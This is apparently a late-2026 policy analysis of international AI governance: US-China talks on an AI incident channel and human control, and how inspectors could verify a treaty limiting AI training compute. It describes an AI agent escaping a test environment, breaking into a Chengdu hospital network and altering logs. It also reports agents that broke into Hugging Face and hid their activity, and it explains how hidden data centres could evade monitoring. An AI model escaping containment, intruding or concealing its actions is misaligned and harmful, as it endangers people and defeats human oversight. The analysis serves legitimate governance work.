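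In early December, the Miami summit, scheduled for December 14 and 15, had yet to take place. According to Oskolkova (2026), in *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20*, negotiators were due to settle the final declaration on December 11 and 12 and disagreed mainly over American proposals to rewrite world trade rules. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the American hosts had cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks and placed AI under innovation. Even a sentence on human control of AI in the declaration would be a surprise, and it would give Burnham something to build on.

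### Weak terms, useful contacts

Chatham House criticizes the UN's consensus process for negotiating down to "the lowest common denominator". Suppose three governments are negotiating how long developers must test a model before release, and the most they would accept is twelve, eight and two weeks respectively. If all must agree, the text will require two weeks, and the third government won't have changed its position. Adding a fourth government could lower that figure but not raise it. A two-thirds vote would produce eight weeks, but the third government could then leave, and if the leading developers are based there, the rule would achieve little. WAICO's voting rule therefore doesn't solve the problem.

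States have sometimes given up their vetoes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* finds that early international bodies could decide by majority when their scope was narrow and their staff were technical experts, who accepted being outvoted more readily than diplomats did. A body that decided only how to classify AI incidents or run a standard test might also be able to decide by majority. Governments would be much less willing to let a majority decide whether a model may be trained.

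The best argument for the weaker bodies is that governments can't negotiate a limit until they roughly agree on what is dangerous and know whom to contact. There is some evidence that agreement on the dangers is growing. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary saw the main international forums converging on similar lists of risks. They also noted that the International AI Safety Report's three categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. Chinese and British officials who use the same categories can at least discuss the same problem, even though their governments belong to different organizations.

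Environmental treaties that began with few obligations have had mixed results. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that required little beyond research and the exchange of information. Two years later they built on it to negotiate the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals. The 1992 climate convention also started with shared science and regular meetings, but global emissions kept rising for decades. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and could develop substitutes. Only a few companies build frontier AI too, but they have no substitute to sell.

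Chatham House expects lasting rules to come only after a crisis, once governments have more to lose from doing nothing than from coordinating. Burnham's announcement fits that forecast on a small scale. It came days after a cyberattack, which he said AI tools had enabled, forced Britain's welfare department to take services offline. But he could also draw on an institute that had been testing frontier models for three years and could give him its assessment of what was coming within days. If a larger crisis comes, governments with such institutes will understand it sooner, and their evaluators will have colleagues abroad who use the same tests. Chinese evaluators are outside that network, so Washington and Beijing would have to rely on whatever contacts they had built with each other.

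## What the United States and China have agreed

In matching statements since 2024, the American and Chinese governments have promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and set up a channel for AI incidents. None of these promises limits what either country may build. A fourth promise, that people must take part in major military decisions, could matter more, but the only evidence for it is one American official's account of a conversation.

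### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open official talks on AI. Their officials met once during Biden's presidency, in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and issued no joint text. The United States sent technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department, while the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led China's delegation. The White House called the talks candid and constructive and said the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, and that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

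The two presidents made more progress at their last meeting, in Lima that November. Both governments reported that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government defined human control, which could arguably include a president having four minutes to approve a target chosen by a machine. The governments also gave each other no way to check that humans kept control.

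The promise also required little change, at least from the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy already required a human "in the loop". China had not made this promise jointly with the United States before, but there was no public sign that it planned to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence is useful mainly because officials on both sides can now quote the same words.

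### Beijing and Washington, 2026

AI barely appeared in what the United States published after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Telegraph India's detailed summary, *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal*, covers two new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, but does not mention AI. The public learned about the AI discussions mainly from officials such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who talked about keeping powerful models away from terrorists. Either government could have dropped such an understanding without visibly breaking a promise.

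The two countries then took up AI in their trade negotiations. In September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, they held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry was evidently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September talks.

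Days later Xi made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and the Chinese version is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They agree on the substance: a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The differences are small but not all trivial:

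- The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and mentions no such agreement. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the wording the Americans use, Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports.
- In the American text, the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, it would take place in November. United Daily News gives the deadline as the fourth quarter.
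- The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The disagreement over names probably doesn't affect what the channel covers, since "super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The lack of a definition of "incident" is a much bigger problem. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

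Trump described China's position differently before and after the summit, which makes it harder to know what the leaders discussed. Before it, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he said that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", and that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If the second account is right, China may have asked for some kind of slowdown and Trump refused, but neither government's text mentions such a request.

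### Did the November dialogue take place?

Preparations began. On October 8 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service. On November 11 the US Treasury released remarks in which Bessent described the incident channel as still under development. He gave no start date or procedure for handling alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). United Daily News then reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for November 27.

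As of early December, neither government was known to have published an account of a meeting on that date. The meeting may have happened quietly, since trade officials often meet by video and publish little. The United States could argue that it has met its deadline anyway. According to the Korea Times, the "next exchange" probably meant the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. Neither government has announced that the channel is working.

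### Shenzhen, November 19

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of that meeting, has only one sentence about AI, in which Xi calls for coordination on safety risks and human control. It does not mention military decisions, the incident channel or the dialogue. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared soon afterwards.

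The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions of it: that people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

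These rules are very different, partly because "involved" is a weaker word than "control". Warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a person would be too slow to approve each shot. The first version might forbid these guns, whereas the second would allow them and much else, including a swarm of drones that chose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack.

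China has not published any confirmation of either version. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with both, but he was speaking about AI in general. The same afternoon, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In it, the three repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks. They did not mention AI, although the declaration would have been a natural place for such a promise. Xi may have agreed in private and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific commitment. Until a Chinese official repeats it, the promise is best treated as an American description of a conversation.

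Even if confirmed, the understanding might change little, because Bessent's second version of it could fit within both countries' existing policies. A Pentagon directive already requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. China told a UN conference in 2022 which autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable. One of the features it listed was that nobody could switch them off once started, so a weapon with an off switch would arguably be acceptable.

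| Meeting | What both governments reported | What only one side reported | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | US: concern about misuse by China. China: protest against US restrictions | Whether to meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing of substance | "Human control"; any means of checking |
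| Beijing, May 2026 | No known matching text on AI | US: talks on keeping powerful models from terrorists | Almost everything |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | US: agreement to say "super intelligence" | "Incident"; contacts; a starting date |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No known matching text on AI | China: Xi's call to keep AI under human control. US: a human role in military decisions | "Major"; "involved" |

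### What an incident channel needs

A working channel would be an exchange of information, the second step on the five-step scale. The 1963 hotline shows that such a channel can be useful. But a hotline needs only two offices and a cable, because the leaders who use it already know what they want to discuss, while an AI channel depends on officials learning quickly about an accident inside a private company.

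The two countries are unequally prepared for that. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. No general federal law requires developers to report AI incidents. If an American agent damaged a Chinese network, Beijing could know about it within hours, while the White House might have to wait for a company to volunteer the information.

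Experts disagree about how serious an incident should be before one government tells the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold gives earlier warning but might produce so many messages that officials stop treating them as urgent. Under Chan's threshold, a government might not send the first message until after the harm had occurred.

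*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that Beijing is thinking about the same details. It proposes that the two sides agree on which model behavior counts as a severe loss of control, how quickly to report it, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. The last item is the most ambitious, because a penalty for not reporting would take the channel beyond an exchange of information, but the post doesn't specify a penalty.

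Treasury and trade officials lead the AI dialogue, while the two militaries have a separate crisis-communication group, which met in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). An escaped AI agent might at first look like an attack, so the military would want to know about it as soon as technical staff did. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

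A channel can also fail because one side does not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

### A night in Chengdu

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking ability one Saturday night. The agent escapes from the test environment and breaks into a hospital group's network in Chengdu to use its computers. By morning the laboratories can't send results to the wards, and two emergency departments are turning ambulances away. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to an American cloud provider and find that the intruder has altered the logs.

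All of this would also be true of a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way. The altered logs are realistic, since VOA reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity in the same way.

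With a working channel, a Chinese duty officer would send the time of the intrusion, the network addresses and a description of the damage, and ask whether the Americans knew anything about it. The American officer would need emergency contacts at each developer and cloud provider, and the authority to demand an answer. Even then, the company might not know. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, the attack took place on July 11–13, but the company did not discover until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Faster detection inside companies may make the channel more useful than anything diplomats negotiate.

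If the company finds the agent within three hours and shuts it down, the Americans should send Beijing the information Chinese engineers need to remove every trace of it. That would be more convincing than simply calling the incident an accident, because an attacker would want to keep its access. The statement alone won't help much, since an attacker would say the same.

In an invented example, Chinese officials think there is a 40% chance that the attack was deliberate. If an attacker would be as likely as an innocent government to call it an accident, hearing that claim leaves the chance at 40%. But if an innocent government would send working removal instructions 90% of the time and an attacker 10% of the time, receiving instructions that work lowers the chance to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.54), or about 7%.

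Those instructions would probably reveal the software flaw that the agent exploited, which makes it difficult to protect sensitive information. Since 2021, China has required technology companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and American officials fear that Chinese intelligence services use these reports. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations. The two governments could agree in advance that a notice will describe how to stop an agent but not how it got in. However, the hospital would still be exposed if the flaw were not fixed.

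Even with better procedures, a duty officer could pass on a false denial in good faith. If an American intelligence agency had deliberately broken into the hospital, the American officer might not know and would deny it. China's officer could do the same. If a few such denials were later found to be false, true ones would become less believable. The channel is therefore most useful for accidents that a company can document, and much less useful for the deliberate attacks that Sisson puts in her second category of incident.

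### Chips and the refusal to slow down

The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. It has restricted direct sales since 2022, though it has changed course several times. By late 2026, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced AI chip China could buy, and only under license. But Chinese companies could avoid the limit by renting computing time abroad. A company in Hangzhou, for example, could train a model on chips in Malaysia.

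On November 16 the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Its new rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met. Experts cited in WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026), an Associated Press report, thought the rule had closed a loophole that gave China access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips.

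China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing has strong options, such as resuming its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing had suspended the ban and that the suspension was due to expire later in November. The wider tariff truce runs until January 10, 2027.

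Diplomacy had some effect on American chip policy. Head Topics cites reports that Trump had put off tougher limits, and quotes him as saying that you don't want "to insult China just before you get there". If he delayed them for that reason, he adjusted his policy to suit a rival, which counts as cooperation under Keohane's broad definition. But the limits were meant to keep China behind, and delaying them did not reduce a shared risk.

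At a press conference on November 20, Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards for super intelligence (SI). According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he also said that "whoever wins SI wins" and indicated that the limits on advanced chips would stay. The trade scholar Cui Fan told the newspaper that the United States seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Amodei wants much the same combination. Bessent goes further, arguing that the American lead itself protects against "dangerous" Chinese models.

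The combination is coherent because an incident channel doesn't help China build AI. For the same reason, a working channel would be little evidence that either country would accept a slowdown. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump has more room to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead, and that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about the effect of that confidence, a Chinese breakthrough could make it harder for Washington to continue even the talks.

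### Scientists and unofficial talks

Unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts continued through the two years in which official AI talks had stalled. This has encouraged the claim that research cooperation grew while policy cooperation broke down. The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, with specialists in governance. They have produced a series of increasingly specific statements:

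- At Ditchley Park in England, in October 2023, participants called for coordinated global action on AI safety and asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it.
- In Beijing, in March 2024, they proposed red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, for example, or help people build weapons of mass destruction.
- In Venice, in September 2024, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification.
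- In Shanghai, in July 2025, they warned that AI systems already showed signs of deception and called for red lines whose observance others could verify.

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, through a private mediation group. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Participants have worked on shared definitions of technical terms.

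These meetings, however, are mostly policy discussions by people without official power. They are poor evidence about joint research, and the data on that are less encouraging. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report* for 2023, the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors had roughly quadrupled since 2010, but it rose by only 2.1 percent in 2021, the slowest growth of that period. When the two governments renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, they left out critical and emerging technologies, including AI. Scientists from both countries did help write the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of priorities for safety research, in 2025. But agreeing on priorities is much easier than doing the research together, particularly if the work requires access to unreleased models.

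The claim about policy is also out of date. There was almost no official contact between the Lima meeting and the spring of 2026, but it has since revived, and in September the governments promised more than they had in Geneva. It is fairer to say that experts kept talking while officials mostly didn't, and that officials could then draw on the experts' work. The Venice participants called for emergency preparation two years before the incident channel. When 玉渊谭天 wrote about the November agenda, it consulted people at the center of the unofficial dialogues and found them more optimistic than a few months earlier. This doesn't prove that the experts caused the agreement, which also followed the Hugging Face breach.

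In unofficial talks, the American participants may learn a good deal about Beijing's thinking, but the Chinese participants can learn much less about what Washington will do. The Chinese participants often advise their government and can't easily depart from its positions, while many of the Americans have no influence on the Trump administration. This weakness grows as official talks become more serious.

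### What China wants

Access to technology is China's most consistent request. In Geneva in 2024, its officials complained about restrictions. In September 2026 Xi said the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026). The AI dialogue also takes place within trade negotiations, where China could easily ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls".

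But China's interest in access may be changing. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it built its own chip industry. He has a reason to play down the harm his government's controls do, but low orders would make sense if Beijing wanted to protect its chipmakers from American competition. In that case, China might still want the most advanced chips, or only an end to new restrictions.

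There is evidence that China wants restraint, but it is weaker. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, and the state-linked agenda for November included consequences for failing to report an incident. Officials who cared only about chips would have little reason to write such a demanding agenda. But these proposals would require almost no delay from Chinese developers. China has not publicly proposed to the United States that both countries limit the training of new models.

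Even if Trump was right that China asked the United States to slow down, that wouldn't prove China wants restraint, because a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader. An offer to bind its own developers equally, without demanding chips in return, would be better evidence. So far, China's record is consistent with wanting both access and safety, and it has asked for them in ways that give up little of its own progress. The same is true of the United States, which wants safety but also wants to keep its lead.

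Beijing did not publicly call off the dialogue in response to the November chip rule. On November 24, eight days after the rule appeared, Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the next meeting as planned for that month. This is weak evidence that China is willing to keep safety talks separate from the chip dispute. In July 2024, by contrast, it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

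In the same Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent has said he expects to exchange practices for testing models before release, so both sides could discuss this without a new mandate. If each government then required its own developers to pass comparable tests, and kept the requirement because the other did, the arrangement would be the first US-China agreement to set a shared condition for releasing advanced AI.

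## Whether a limit on AI development could be verified

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check that the other was complying. If both countries admitted inspectors, those inspectors could probably enforce a limit on the very largest training runs with today's tools. They could not yet rule out a hidden site with a few thousand chips and would struggle to catch a small team doing forbidden research.

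### Why inspectors would count chips

Developers improve AI with better algorithms, more data and more computing power. A researcher can memorize an algorithm and take it abroad, and anyone can copy a dataset, but computing power comes from advanced chips, which are expensive physical objects that very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements, describes how narrow the supply chain is. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. China has begun to produce its own AI chips, which widens the chain slightly.

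Frontier training also takes thousands of these chips, usually in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Researchers measure the computing capacity of such sites in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that draws 700 watts. A site with hundreds of thousands of H100s needs as much power as a small city.

Governments would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Limiting computing power instead is like the 1978 rule on oil tankers, which regulated the ships' tanks because inspectors could see those but not the discharges. Computing power is a rough substitute for ability, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations.

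### What the draft agreement would require

The MIRI draft that Lifland's group uses as a model is a full treaty text with commentary. In Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the aim is to stop progress toward superintelligence until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. The draft sorts training runs by size:

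- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a new model. For further training of models that already exist, the ban starts at 10^23.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must hand over its code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written permission.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without asking.

The ban would start at a hundredth of California's threshold. It would forbid training another model with as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

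Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models.

A technical body would coordinate the inspections under an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Each would have a veto, and each would keep watching the other with its own satellites and spies. A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order closer monitoring, call for sanctions or make the violator give up chips. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the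 facilities involved, and the others would promise not to retaliate.

The veto is a serious flaw. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole council, and so does a finding that someone has broken the agreement. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired these inspections, gives the accused country no right to refuse one, although *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no country has yet used the power to demand one. Under the draft, a refusal would look suspicious, but the accuser would have few options beyond its own sanctions and force.

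### Counting the chips

Inspectors would first need to know how many chips exist and who has them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and the remainder to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of a secret cluster, but it is still enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

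The United States currently tracks chips mainly to enforce its export controls. The agency responsible has a small budget and outdated technology, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Chips often pass from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and any of them can forge documents. Officials can visit a data center and compare serial numbers, but visits are expensive and inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men connected with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replicas with the right serial-number stickers in place of the missing servers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

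A cheaper method would measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Avellar and Grunewald think this method could be in use within about a year, but nobody yet enforces export controls this way. The method gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), current chips also probably aren't secure enough to prevent tampering with the mechanism. A government might be able to tamper with it even if an ordinary smuggler could not.

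The draft proposes that inspectors track each new chip from the factory to a declared data center, and that production stop at any plant where they can't. This looks feasible because there are so few plants, and Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. Diverting chips during shipping would be easier, as would stockpiling them secretly before the agreement takes effect. A stockpile is the greater worry because tracking new chips would never reveal it. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

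### Finding hidden data centers

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents is still mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide it. The main clue is its cooling system. Such a site gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, even though the building may cover only about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. Smaller sites use more ordinary cooling equipment.

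The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach two possible limits, assuming its chips run at half their peak speed. The lower limit comes from the draft, and the higher one, 10^27 operations, appears in two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations | Visible signs, without concealment |
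|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | About 4 months | A very large building with its own heavy power lines |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | About 3 years | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | About 32 years | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 4 months | About 320 years | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

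A site just too small for satellites to pick out could break the draft's limit in little more than a day. Breaking the higher limit would take the same site about three years, giving whistleblowers and spies much longer to find it. Governments could therefore police a high limit far more easily than a low one, but a high limit might permit the systems they want to prevent. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs. As a result, their agreement depends on finding very small clusters. In their timetable, registering the smallest clusters takes about two years, although the treaty text allows 120 days.

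The evidence for the 10,000 figure is also limited. As Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, it rests on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. The result is good evidence that outsiders can detect sites of this size, but it doesn't establish the smallest site anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones than a researcher with public images can.

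A government that tried to hide a site would have a better chance. Koopmanschap and Barten think even hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A state could put its chips in a mine or disguise them as another business that uses a lot of power, such as cryptocurrency mining. Officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. Electricity records would help inspectors find unusual users, but a government running a secret site may also control the company that keeps the records.

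Inspectors would therefore have to combine methods. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about sites on the seabed, which no single detection method would rule out. If three methods each have a 50 percent chance of finding a site and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 percent. But a mine would hide the chips from both ordinary and infrared satellites, so those two would probably fail together. Information from people would also help because it fails for different reasons. Data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking the suppliers of those parts for their records.

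### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they need to tell permitted work from forbidden work. The draft mostly allows inference, meaning the use of a finished model, and restricts training. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so inspectors could require slower cables between chips to hinder training. They could also install cameras and check the cluster's power use against the owner's account of which jobs ran when.

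Inspectors could then rerun a small random sample of those jobs to see whether they get the same results. If an owner had lied about 1 percent of its jobs, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the false ones. This works only if the owner can't alter the records after learning which jobs the inspectors have chosen.

Cameras and human inspectors are available now, but much of the other verification technology is still at the research stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would tap a cluster's network traffic and record evidence of it for later checks. Two sides could rely on the record without agreeing on a processor they both trust. This would be valuable between the United States and China, but the device is only a schematic design so far and would not reveal anything about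 undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to monitor themselves securely are two to five years away. Until then, their draft relies on inspectors with continuous access and requires owners to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify. Switching chips off is easy to check but would be extremely expensive for the owners.

The draft's distinction between training and inference has also become less useful. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues could reasonably write that existing models did not seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. A year later, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only light supervision. Inspectors would now have to check not only whether anyone is training a new model but also what people are asking existing models to do. AI companies already scan requests for signs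 of attempts to make biological weapons, for example, and they could scan for AI research too. Scher expects it would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the scanning covers everything, and users could disguise what they were doing.

### Detecting banned research

Limiting computing power would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to need less of it. The draft therefore also restricts research on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

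Research into new AI methods leaves few physical traces. Scher cites a finding that developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the innovations in the leading models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. His own draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so a few researchers could do important forbidden work without inspectors checking their equipment. Inspectors would also have to judge an experiment's purpose, since a method that improves a medical model may also improve a general one.

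Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to test them on bigger clusters, where inspectors could read the code and notice an unfamiliar method. Inspectors would also have few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research. He guesses that making the work a crime would reduce total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

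Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, many of which would give inspectors broad powers. At companies that had declared themselves, inspectors would need to see code, research plans and records of experiments, and might station auditors there permanently. These auditors would resemble the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept, except that some would be foreign officials. To investigate a suspected secret project, inspectors would need to interview researchers privately and have warrants to search homes and computers. Scher warns that a government could misuse such powers to spy on its opponents or suppress legitimate research.

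Some of the intrusive inspection could be automated. An AI system might read a company's code and report only possible violations, so that foreign inspectors didn't see the rest. But inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted all of its code and that nobody had tricked the system.

Scher considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence the most effective tools for detecting a secret government project. He suggests paying informants, as the US securities regulator does, which gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. His draft also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families. These incentives would probably work better in an open society than in one where an engineer's phone is monitored and her relatives can't easily leave. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a biological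 weapons program that violated a 1972 treaty, and Western governments did not learn its full scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspections, but the case suggests that many people can keep a secret for years.

Automating AI research would make a limit harder to verify. If AI systems did most of the research, a secret project would need fewer people who might reveal it, and little else beyond chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore considers undeclared data centers the hardest problem for checking research as well.

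### Secrecy and sovereignty

Even if the technology worked, governments might refuse to let inspectors use it. The United States would have to admit Chinese officials to sites that hold trade secrets and perhaps military secrets, and China would have to admit American officials to its own. Koopmanschap and Barten did not study legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, but they say these may stop verification before any technical limit does.

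Arms control provides some precedents for verification. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles leaving a missile plant, but couldn't enter the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and thousands of seals, and promises to protect the secrets it learns. Under the draft, which borrows from both, inspectors could examine training data at the site but not take it away, and sensitive facilities could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

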